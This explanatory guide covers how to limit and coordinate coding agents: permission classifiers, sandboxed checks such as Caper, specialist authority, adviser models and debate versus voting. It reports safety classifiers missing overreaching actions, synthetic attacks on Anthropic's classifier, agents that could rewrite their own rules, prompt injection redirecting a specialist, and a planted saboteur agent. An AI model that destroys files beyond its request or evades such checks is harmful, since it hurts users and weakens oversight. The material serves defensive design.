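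Ji and colleagues stress that the 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult, while Anthropic took its cases from ordinary work. They ran each request once, with one model, on artificial tasks. A Claude model judged whether each action was safe, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases. The results apply to auto mode as it was in April 2026.

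When auto mode launched, Anthropic warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier lacks context about the environment. It recommended that users continue to work in isolated environments. In its engineering account, Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It does not present auto mode as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

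That is a fair answer to the 81% if users know when their own requests are ambiguous, but often they won't. The owner who says "clean up the old payment data" probably knows which records they mean and may not notice that the agent doesn't. A team can at least test how well its own check works. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) provides a suitable design. It presents the same operation in four authorisation contexts, so a model cannot get every answer right by judging the command alone.

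### Judging what a command does

A second model also has trouble when the harm isn't visible in the command. Suppose the owner asks the refund agent to run the database migration, and the script also deletes three tables. The request and the command are both ordinary, and the deletion appears only in the script.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this situation and built a system called Caper to deal with it. Before each shell command, Caper saves the state of the agent's container. It then runs the command there with the network switched off and records effects such as changed files and attempted connections. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the second model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why. In the migration case, the report showed the database shrinking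 from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the migration that the user wanted.

The researchers created 102 tasks in which a program the user had asked for also destroyed a protected file. They paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and the same command. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without any check, in 62.7% with auto mode and in 7.8% with Caper. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, but this rose to 61.8% when its second model had to decide without the report. More caution is a poor substitute for that information because the dangerous and harmless commands look identical.

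The auto mode figure doesn't describe the product as customers use it, because Wu and colleagues ran it with a classifier and an agent from other companies. The comparison between the two methods is sounder because both ran inside Claude Code with the same two models. Replacing the built-in classifier with Caper cut the harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks written by another group, the reduction was much smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

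Who judges the effects also matters. A rival system, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and left it to undo the bad ones. Harm remained in 35.3% of the dangerous tasks, mostly in tasks where the agent never undid anything.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its container. It therefore suits the new database structure, which the agent can try on a copy, but it cannot undo payments or emails. Wu and colleagues still recommend human review for high-stakes actions.

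### Changes to auto mode since March

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier's input now also includes the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, whether there is any. Its default model has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Ordinary edits inside the project still skip the classifier, but auto mode sends it changes to certain protected files, including the repository's settings and most of Claude Code's own configuration, so the agent can't freely rewrite the rules that limit it.

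Some of these additions followed tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reported in August that the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the company strengthened it. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real work. The improvement also does not show how the current version would handle the ambiguous requests in the April stress test, which are a different problem from attacks.

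In March, the classifier blocked pushes directly to the main branch by default. It now allows them, but still blocks production deployments and merging a pull request that no human has approved. A team that deploys automatically after each change to the main branch should therefore add an ask rule for pushes and keep branch protection on. It should also read the release notes, because an update can change what its agent may decide.

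OpenAI's Codex has a comparable automatic reviewer, but Wu and colleagues note that in Codex's default sandbox the reviewer checks only requests that reach outside the workspace.

### Limits for the refund agent

The shop could combine the three kinds of limit like this:

| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reading the code and editing it on a branch | The project folder |
| Running the tests | A narrow allow rule |
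| Trying the new database structure | A sandbox with a copy of the database |
| Downloading a tool or calling an outside service | The classifier |
| Pushing to the main version | An ask rule and branch protection |
| Deleting production records | No password for the live database, and a deny rule |

The classifier handles actions that are too varied for fixed rules and where a miss would be unpleasant but bearable. The payment records should not depend on it at all, because even at its lowest plausible miss rate it would miss about one overreaching action in eleven.

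These limits have to hold when the agent passes part of its work to another agent. In the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so anything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction at the handover, while the user's own request is still there for comparison, and review the second agent's actions before the results go back. If the refund agent told a database agent to clear out the old payment records, the handover would be the classifier's last chance to compare that instruction with the owner's request.

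## Giving a decision to a specialist agent

When the refund agent hands the database work to a database agent, the two may disagree, and the handover alone doesn't settle whose choice takes effect. For example, the refund agent may propose adding refund columns to the orders table, while the database agent recommends a separate refunds table because a customer may return two items from one order on different days.

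The team can let the specialist advise, decide or only veto. If the database agent advises, the refund agent reads the recommendation and may still add its columns. If the database agent decides, the separate table goes into the change whatever the refund agent prefers. If the database agent has only a veto, it can reject the columns, but the refund agent makes the next proposal.

### What advice, decision and veto each suit

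Advice suits decisions where the first agent has information the specialist lacks, and where a mistake would do little harm or a test would expose it. The refund agent has read the whole request and the surrounding code, whereas the database agent may have seen little beyond the tables.

Letting the specialist decide makes sense when it is measurably better at that kind of decision and the question falls mostly within its area. The database structure is a good candidate, provided the refund agent tells the database agent what the design depends on, such as partial refunds. The database agent would decide only what goes on the branch, and the data owner would still release the script to the live database.

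A veto works best when the specialist can check the work against a requirement that is already written down. It is a poor way to get a good design, since a database agent that can only refuse may reject three bad structures without the shop getting a good one. A veto also protects only against harm from acting, so mistakenly vetoing an urgent security fix leaves the vulnerability in place.

The rule on who may authorise refunds is different, because no agent is a specialist in what the owner wants. An agent with access to the sales records could tell the owner how many refunds each limit would send to a manager, but the owner has to choose the limit. Once the owner has decided that only managers may authorise refunds above $200, a security agent can hold a veto over any code that lets other employees do so.

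Permissions have to match the authority the specialist is given. If the database agent makes the decision, the shop could let only that agent edit the folder of database scripts. If the agent has only a veto, a required check is enough, and if it only advises, it needs no permission to change anything.

### A stronger model as adviser

The adviser can be a more capable model. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a pattern in which a cheaper model, the executor, does the whole task and consults a stronger one on decisions it can't reasonably resolve. The stronger model reads the work so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It has no tools, so the executor can ignore the signal to stop.

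Anthropic reports that its mid-priced model, Sonnet, solved 2.7 percentage points more of a set of 300 programming problems when it could consult the larger Opus, and that the cost per task was 11.9% lower. The runs with and without Opus also used different reasoning settings, so access to Opus may not account for all of the difference.

An independent test found a larger benefit, which depended heavily on when the executor got advice. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, paired a cheap Gemini model with a stronger one on 50 software-repair tasks and ran each task three times:

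| Who decides when to consult | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (cheap model alone) | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| The system's own coordinating agent | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| A fixed rule (start, end and when stalled) | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| A learned rule | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Nobody (strong model alone) | 0 | 62.0% | $45.90 |

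The coordinating agent rarely asked, and 77% of its requests came in the last third of the work, when most choices were probably already made.

The learned rule comes from a small controller outside both models. At each possible moment for a consultation, it notes the stage of the work, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the executor has already had advice. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible situations. On separate training tasks, the controller tried both consulting and staying silent, and scored each choice by

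*G* = *Y* − *κN*

where *Y* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, *N* is the number of consultations from that moment on, and *κ* is the price of one consultation. It then consulted only where the average score had been higher. On a more varied set of command-line tasks, the learned rule solved no more than the fixed one, so a small shop could reasonably start with the fixed rule.

Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, also warns that executors tend to ask for advice too rarely on coding tasks. It recommends consulting once after reading the relevant files and before writing anything, then again after the tests have run. The refund agent would therefore ask about the table structure after looking at the existing tables and before drafting the script. Asking too early can also hurt performance. On tasks where the executor would normally first ask at its seventh turn or later,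 reminding it to ask at the second turn was associated with a drop of three to four percentage points.

### When the executor ignores the advice

Under the learned rule, ignored advice was the main problem in 58% of the failed software-repair runs. Sowietzki and colleagues used a model to classify the failures, and human checkers confirmed that in these cases the executor had received relevant advice and did not act on it. Some of these runs might have failed even if the executor had followed the advice.

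Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution*, saw something similar with three specialist models that review an executor's next step but have no tools. In one run each, their system passed 78 of 89 command-line tasks and the executor alone passed 62. But only 20 of the 186 reviewed rounds contained substantive advice. Twelve of those proposed a different step, and the executor partly adopted two of the proposals and fully adopted none. Those two seem unlikely to account for the sixteen extra tasks. Before each review, the executor also wrote a short memo of its next action, the facts it had verified and what was unresolved. The executor alone wrote no such memo, so the memo may have contributed to the improvement, and so may chance.

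The executor is sometimes right to ignore advice, because it may have evidence that the adviser missed or underweighted. Anthropic's suggested instructions tell the executor to give the advice serious weight, and to depart from it if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts a specific claim. A passing test of the executor's own is not enough reason to depart from the advice, since it may not check for the problem the advice was meant to prevent. If the executor's evidence conflicts with the advice, it should describe the conflict to the adviser in one more call. For example, if the database agent says that no other program reads the orders table, but the refund agent has found one that does, the refund agent should report that program and ask again before choosing a structure.

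The shop also needs to be able to read the advice afterwards to tell whether a mistake came from the adviser or the executor. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), which describes an adviser that writes separate guidance for each input, counts readable advice as a benefit of using text. But when Anthropic's tool uses the newest Opus model as adviser, the advice comes back encrypted and only the executor can read it. A team that wants a record needs an adviser model that returns plain text.

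### Teams that knew who the expert was

Groups of agents can also fail to follow an expert, even when told who it is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four answered individually, discussed for four rounds and then answered again. The majority's final answer counted as the team's. The expert had one vote like the others, so the team could follow the expert only if other members chose to defer.

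Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In two of them, the team ranks 15 items by usefulness for survival after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. Each team was made up of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, GPT-4o-mini agents or two of each, and both models are far behind the best of late 2026. In the main version, one agent received all the expert information. The researchers either didn't mention this to the team or told it which agent had the most accurate ranking and instructed the others to start from that ranking and avoid averaging. They measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position.

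With the expert named, the teams' error averaged 25.4 on the moon task, compared with 14.8 for the expert alone. The team and expert errors were 30.6 and 20.0 on the yacht task, and 4.6 and 2.5 on the election task. Naming the expert made almost no difference on the two survival tasks. Teams in which all four agents had the expert information did about as well as a single expert, so the discussion itself did not cause the higher error.

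The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised. In one, the expert explained why a heating unit should stay low on the list, and another agent praised the expert's points but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. On the moon and election tasks, teams that compromised more did worse (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69 with the shortfall), and teams whose other members deferred more to the expert did better (−0.44 and −0.68). The yacht task showed the same tendency, but it could be due to chance. These correlations can't prove that compromise caused the errors, but the effect of changing the instructions also suggests that it did. When the researchers told the agents to copy the expert's ranking by default, the error on the moon task fell from 23.2 to 16.8, which was still higher than the expert's 13.6. A shop that wants its agents to copy the database agent could skip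 the discussion.

In software, a compromise can be worse than either proposal. If the two agents settled on a refunds table plus refund columns in the orders table, the shop would record each refund twice, and the two amounts could differ.

Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight on the three ranking tasks. Larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three, whether or not they knew who the expert was.

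### What the 41% figure measures

The paper's abstract gives losses of up to 41.1% on AI benchmarks and says that teams fell short even when they knew who the expert was. But the published range, 6.3% to 41.1%, comes from runs in which nobody named the expert. It also compares the team with a ceiling, the score it would get if it always picked a member with the right answer whenever there was one. No single member scored that high. On 100 questions per benchmark, the results were:

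| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

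These teams combined models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o. When the expert was named, the team beat its best single model on four of the five benchmarks, and its gap to the ceiling shrank to between 3.7% and 24.2%. However, the researchers chose the expert for each question based on which models had answered it correctly, and a team in real use could not know that. On multiple-choice questions, the ceiling also includes lucky guesses.

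Without that help, the teams did slightly worse than their best single model on four benchmarks and much worse on mathematics. This comparison is more useful to an organization that knows which agent is best. The clear evidence that agents fail to defer to a named expert comes from the ranking tasks, which used older, cheaper models. None of the tasks involved changing software.

### When compromise protects the team

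The same habit may protect a team against sabotage. Pappu and colleagues gave one member of a team the worst possible ranking on the survival tasks and told it to sabotage the result. The teams' performance barely suffered, perhaps because the other members diluted the saboteur's ranking just as they diluted the expert's. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and they did not present the saboteur to the team as an expert.

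If a database agent has sole authority and a prompt injection in the database documentation redirects it, no other agent can outvote it. A specialist that reads material from outside the company should therefore not also be able to apply its decisions to a live system. Tests on a copy of the database and the data owner's approval protect against mistakes without relying on other agents to talk the specialist out of them.

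### The arithmetic of deference

Suppose a database agent is right 90% of the time on a certain class of decision, and two general agents are right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right if at least two of them are:

- all three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- the specialist and one general agent are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432
- only the two general agents are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

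The total is 79.2%, so the vote is wrong about twice as often as the specialist alone.

Weighted voting gives better agents more say, and the right weights follow from probability theory. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely beforehand. An agent with accuracy *p* votes for A with probability *p* if A is right and 1 − *p* if B is right. Its vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by *p*/(1 − *p*). If the agents' errors are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Each vote should therefore have the weight

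*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and the answer with the larger total weight is the more probable one. The specialist's weight is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, and each general agent's is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Even together, the general agents have only 0.81, so the specialist should prevail every time. It would take six such agents, all voting against the specialist, to outweigh it.

The general agents' votes still help show how likely the specialist is to be right. The specialist is right about 95% of the time when both general agents agree with it, and 80% of the time when both disagree. The shop might let the specialist's choice stand either way, but have a person look at it when both general agents disagree, before doing anything expensive.

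When the other two agents are each 60% accurate, the specialist does better deciding alone only if its accuracy is above about 69%, the point where its weight equals their combined weight of 0.81.

This calculation assumes that exactly one of two possible answers is correct, that both kinds of error are equally harmful, that the team knows each agent's accuracy, and that the agents err independently. A database can usually be structured in more than two ways, and several may be acceptable. Independence is the least realistic assumption. If the two general agents run on the same model, they will often make the same mistake, and their two votes may provide little more evidence than one.

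### Measuring whether an agent is a specialist

The calculation depends on the specialist being 90% accurate, and beginning its instructions with "You are a senior database engineer" doesn't make it that accurate. Pappu and colleagues point out that giving copies of one model different roles does not give them different knowledge. Better tools or documentation can make an agent more skilled, but the team has to check that they do.

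A model's general reputation is an unreliable guide too. In Pappu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-4o by 22.5 percentage points on the science questions but scored 2.5 points lower on the short factual ones. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that engineers at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, found one of OpenAI's general models better at planning than a version trained specifically for coding.

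The shop could collect past database changes whose results it knows, including some it later had to reverse. It must leave out any that were used to write the database agent's instructions. It would then hide the results and have both the database agent and the general agent choose a structure for each case. If both agents run on the same model, the test also shows whether the database agent's instructions and tools make a difference. How the agents score is evidence only about that class of decision, and the shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

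A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the agent's accuracy. If the agent gets 18 of 20 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 97% (the 95% Wilson interval). The lower end is barely above 69%, the accuracy at which a majority vote would do just as well. If the agent gets 90 of 100 right, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%.

A difference of one percentage point in a specialist's error rate can change which option is cheapest. In the earlier cost comparison, a discussion was the cheapest way to decide the database structure, at $65. The specialist's expected cost was $81.50, assuming it was wrong 4% of the time. If tests showed that it was wrong only 3% of the time, its expected cost would fall to $61.50 and it would become the cheapest choice.

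### Equal peers or one owner in coding

Coding experiments have mostly tested whether agents of equal standing can work together, not whether they defer to a specialist. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one feature each to build in the same code base. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. The researchers then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

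Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed which values their code should use. On the refund task, two changes could merge without conflict even though one agent stores amounts in cents and the other reads them as dollars. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, one agent announced its plan and the other proceeded as if that work didn't exist, and in 32% an agent failed to keep a commitment. Some successful runs included an explicit division of roles that both agents had confirmed.

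The comparison is with one agent working alone, so it doesn't show that two agents would do better if one of them had the final say. Lin's account is more relevant because it compares two ways of organizing a group of agents. Cursor first gave its agents equal status and had them claim tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three while they waited for access to the file. Even after Cursor fixed the waiting, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, which no agent took responsibility for. Cursor then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which complete them, and added a judge that decides after each cycle whether to continue. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems, and hundreds of agents could work on one project.

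This is a company's description of its own system. It has no controlled comparison, and the new arrangement changed several things at once. It supports giving each task an owner more than it supports any particular choice of owner. Together with *CooperBench*, it is a reason to make one agent responsible for the database structure before two agents start building on it.

Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts between the workers' changes. Lin writes that the integrator created more bottlenecks than it solved, and that the workers could already handle conflicts themselves. A specialist with a veto over every change could easily cause the same trouble. The shop should limit the security agent's veto to changes that affect payments or permissions, so that it can't block a change that only renames a function.

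## Running a discussion among agents for a fixed number of rounds

The shop has no specialist in splitting a refund list into pages. It could use page numbers or continue from the last entry, and the evidence for choosing between them is in the code and in how support staff use the list. Several agents could look for that evidence, so this is a reasonable question for a discussion, provided that discussion works better than ways of using several agents that take less computation.

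### The procedure

1. The team writes down the question, the evidence the agents may consult, the number of discussion rounds and the decision rule.
2. Each agent answers alone and gives its reasons.
3. In a discussion round, every agent reads other agents' answers and reasons, then keeps or revises its own answer. All of them revise at the same time, so no agent gets the last word.
4. The discussion stops after the set number of rounds, whether or not the agents agree.
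5. The decision rule turns the final answers into one outcome.

Suppose two of three agents first choose page numbers, while the third chooses to continue from the last entry because it found that refunds arrive every few minutes during a sale. In the discussion round, the other two can check that claim and change their minds, but the third may instead give in to the majority even though it was right. A discussion is only worth having if it corrects the majority more often than it leads an agent to abandon a right answer.

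Each agent should give its first answer before seeing the others' answers. If the second agent reads the first one's answer before giving its own, its agreement adds little evidence. Answering separately also shows how much the agents disagree before they influence one another, and gives the team an independent vote to compare with the final result.

Researchers count rounds differently. Many count the agents' independent first answers as round one, so their "three rounds" means those answers followed by two rounds of discussion.

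### What each agent reads

If every agent reads every other agent's answer, *n* agents read *n*(*n* − 1) answers per round, which is 20 for five agents and 90 for ten. Letting each agent read only two others cuts this to 10 and 20. In a relay, each agent reads only the previous answer. This requires even less reading, but only the first agent answers independently, and later agents can repeat its mistake. A moderator can also read everything and send the agents a report, which keeps their reading short, but anything the moderator leaves out or gets wrong affects them all.

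*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared three discussion formats with teams of five agents. It made little difference whether agents read all the other answers or only some. Teams did much worse when a central agent combined the answers into an updated one each round. With one of the two models, accuracy on arithmetic after two discussion rounds was 43% in the central format and 76% when agents read all the other answers. Because the central agent rewrote the answer, the result is weaker evidence about a moderator who only reports what the others wrote.

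### A committee that tests a web shop

Hachalli Karanam and Kennady (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing*, used discussion for much smaller decisions. Their committee tests a website as a trial user would, deciding on one action at a time, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.

In round one, each agent looks at a screenshot and the session history, then proposes an action with a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In round two, each agent reads all the proposals and may change its own. About 20% of proposals changed in this round. In round three, the system adds up the confidence scores for each action and carries out the action with the highest total.

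A single agent completed 78.0% of the test tasks, while committees of two, three and four completed 100%, 95.3% and 91.7%. In a separate test with 20 planted bugs, a single agent missed five and raised three false alarms, and a committee of three missed two and raised one.

These results can't show that the discussion helped, because Hachalli Karanam and Kennady did not test a committee that voted on its first proposals. Four in five proposals stayed the same during the discussion, so such a vote would often have picked the same action. The run counts for the paper's experiments also add up to more than its stated total of 84, and several of its references look like placeholders. The paper is therefore more useful as a worked example of the procedure than as evidence that it works.

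### Several answers, or the talking?

A discussion among five agents differs from a single agent's answer in two ways: there are five answers, and the agents talk. Choi and colleagues separated the two by also counting the five first answers as a vote. They used seven sets of questions, covering areas such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense, and two small models. Average accuracy was:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
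|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All read all, two discussion rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All read all, five discussion rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each reads some, two discussion rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Each reads some, five discussion rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Central agent, two discussion rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent, five discussion rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

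The vote was also much cheaper, since it needed five answers and two discussion rounds bring the total to fifteen.

The averages overstate the vote's lead with Qwen, because most of it comes from the arithmetic questions. Without them, the vote and the best discussion format tie at about 73%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, did almost equally well with either method on the two question sets used to test it. The experiment shows that nearly all the benefit on these questions came from having several answers, but it doesn't show that discussion is harmful. The models tested were already small in 2025.

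### Why talking may leave the average unchanged

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. If its urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, the agent is right 60% of the time. In a discussion round, the agent reads a set of answers, including its own, and adds a ball of the matching colour to its urn for each one.

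Let *S* be the number of balls in the urn, *p* the share that stands for the right answer, and *n* the number of answers the agent reads. If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, it should expect *np* right answers among them. The expected new share is then

(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

With ten balls and five answers, the share rises from 60% to 73% if all five answers are right, and falls to 47% if only one is. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, is still exactly 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may rise or fall on a given evening but stays the same on average.

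Voting does help in this model. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they hold one discussion round before voting, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but the same earlier answers have swayed all five, so they tend to be right or wrong together. This lowers the majority's accuracy slightly, to 67.5%.

The model's main weakness is that its agents count answers and ignore reasons. An agent that reads "two refunds disappeared from page two when I tested it" adds one ball, just as it would for an unsupported guess. If good arguments persuade agents more often than bad ones, the average should rise. In Choi and colleagues' experiments it hardly moved, which supports the model for those agents and those questions.

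Choi and colleagues also tested a version in which agents could not change a right answer once they had given it. With Qwen, this raised accuracy after five rounds of all-read-all discussion from about 71% to 83%, but it requires knowing the right answer. They also tried a practical substitute, in which an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority answer. This reached about 76% after two rounds, roughly the same as the vote.

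If coding agents can run their proposals between rounds, they could keep those that pass a test and drop those that fail. Choi and colleagues didn't try this, and it would only help with mistakes that a test can detect.

### The same budget for both

Voting took less computing than discussion in Choi and colleagues' comparison, so discussion may improve answers only because it uses more computing. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this by giving both methods the same number of answers. In the discussion, three agents each answered once at the start and once in each of two rounds, for nine answers in total. In the vote, the same model answered nine times independently. They tested 23 openly available models, most of them small. Over four sets of questions, the average accuracy was 80.4% for one agent, 84.4% for the discussion and 84.8% for the vote. The vote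 was clearly better on common-sense questions, at 80.6% to 78.3%, and the other three sets showed no reliable difference.

The discussion used 3.4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as the other method. Agents wrote about the same amount under both methods, but in a discussion each agent also has to reread the others' answers in every round. The discussion took 1.6 times as long.

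Discussion turned a wrong answer into a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 4.0%. This doesn't fit a martingale model, which predicts no change on average, so the agents must have given some weight to reasons. But six more independent answers improved the result at least as much as discussion did.

Ten teams of mixed models also tried different numbers of rounds:

| Discussion rounds after the first answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
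|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 84.6% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 87.5% | 87.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange. The weakest team rose from 61.5% to 74.2% in that exchange and then lost some of the gain.

When the majority of first answers was wrong, discussion overturned it 63.7% of the time in teams of different models and 42.9% of the time in teams of identical models. But across 80 mixed teams, discussion reached 88.4% accuracy, while a vote among nine independent answers from the models in those teams reached 89.4%. This is probably because nine answers from different models produce a wrong majority less often than three do, so there are fewer mistakes to correct. A team with access to several models should probably use them for independent answers first.

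*Beyond Symmetric Agents* did not test code generation. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the strongest models get nearly all school-style questions right, which leaves discussion little to improve. The results may therefore not apply to strong models working on harder questions. The eight teams made up only of the strongest models in the pool scored 93.7% with discussion and 93.2% without it. That half-point gain is a weak basis for choosing discussion, though it suggests that stronger models might get more from it.

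### Two ways to get a misleading result

A discussion can fail because it becomes too long. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a discussion grows every round. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, some of the models returned empty final answers when the discussion filled the window, and these counted as wrong. One model scored 24% on hard science questions with a window of 16,000 tokens and 82% with 131,000. Before the researchers fixed this, discussion appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting, but afterwards the two were level.

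A limit can also lower voting's score. In an early trial on the hard science questions, discussion led voting by four points, partly because the software capped how long some models could reason and the independent answers reached that cap. After the researchers raised the cap, the two methods tied.

Ferreira and colleagues advise making the context window at least as large as agents × rounds × tokens per turn, counting the first answers as a round. Three agents that each write 10,000 tokens per turn need 90,000 tokens for their first answers and two discussion rounds. The refund agents would also need room for the code they are discussing.

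Giving the agents maximally different personalities lowered average accuracy from 84.4% to 81.9%, and giving three agents nearly identical ones lowered it more. The characters included a pirate captain and a Zen master, so the result is weak evidence about an agent with a list of security checks to go through. It is still a good reason not to add roles just for variety.

### A result in favour of discussion

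*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) found that discussion was more accurate than voting with the same number of model calls. The agents inferred product details that a shop's listing doesn't state, such as the neckline of a dress, from the product's photo and title. Two GPT-4o agents each gave a first answer and then held four rounds of discussion, using ten calls in total. They were correct on 87.91% of 1,610 products, compared with 86.69% for a vote among ten independent answers and 85.68% for a single answer.

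The 87.91% figure is probably too high. Another table in the paper gives 86.83% for the same two agents and the same number of rounds, only about two products better than the vote. The higher figure exactly matches the result of taking the best score in each of the five product areas, regardless of how many rounds produced it. A team that has to fix the number of rounds in advance can't choose scores that way.

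The evidence for discussion is stronger for the shorter version. Two agents with a single discussion round reached 87.42% with four calls, getting about twelve more products right than the ten-answer vote. That difference could be chance, and Huang and Caragea matched calls, not tokens. Still, the task required agents to combine a picture with text, and one agent's explanation could draw another's attention to a detail it had missed, which can't happen in a vote. The paging question is similar if one agent has read the database code and another has read how the support screen uses it.

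More discussion didn't help here either. By the second round, GPT-4o agents were introducing more errors than they corrected. With one discussion round, teams of three, four and five agents all did worse than teams of two. When Huang and Caragea paired a strong model with a weak one, the weak one improved a great deal, but the strong one sometimes adopted the weak one's mistakes. This fits the earlier finding that teams of agents often fail to defer to an expert.

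### Predicting which cases gain

If discussion helps in some cases and hurts in others, a team would want to know which to expect before starting one. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, looked for a way to predict this. They gave two small models 300 questions that require combining several facts. For each question, the model answered three times independently, and two copies of it also held a discussion that ended with a moderator's verdict. Picking a method that got each question right whenever one did, with a single direct answer also among the options, would have raised accuracy by about 14 points over using the best method for every question.

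They then looked at how far the three independent answers agreed. With Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Three independent answers | Questions | Discussion corrected the vote | Discussion spoiled the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Discussion helped only when all three answers differed. The second model, Ministral 3 8B, showed the same pattern more weakly, with 14 corrections and 9 spoiled answers in that group. This seems to be because the vote is usually wrong when there is no majority, which leaves few correct answers for discussion to spoil.

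Discussing only when no two answers agreed beat the best single method by 1.3 points with one model and 1.7 with the other, but both differences could be due to chance. The rule also misses most of the useful discussions. With Llama, at least two answers agreed on 31 of the 47 questions that discussion corrected. Counting votes can't distinguish these questions from the ones that discussion made wrong.

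Hu and colleagues also tried using a model's willingness to change its answer as a signal for what to discuss. When all three answers agreed, they asked the model for one reason its answer might be wrong and whether it wanted to change the answer. Llama changed its answer all 127 times, including 66 when it had been right, so the test was useless for deciding what to discuss. The wording of the request may have caused the changes.

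### Discussion in longer tasks

Most of these experiments used questions with short answers, so votes were easy to count. Two coding agents rarely write the same program, but a team can still vote on a choice, such as which paging method to use, before anyone writes the code. For complete programs, the team can have several agents work independently and use tests to choose among the results.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four types of team on tasks that take many steps. They tested 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and total computing the same. Two of the six sets of tasks were fixing real software problems and working at a command line. In the type of team closest to a discussion, agents exchanged messages as equals. In the others, they worked separately, reported to a coordinator, or reported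 to a coordinator and also messaged each other directly.

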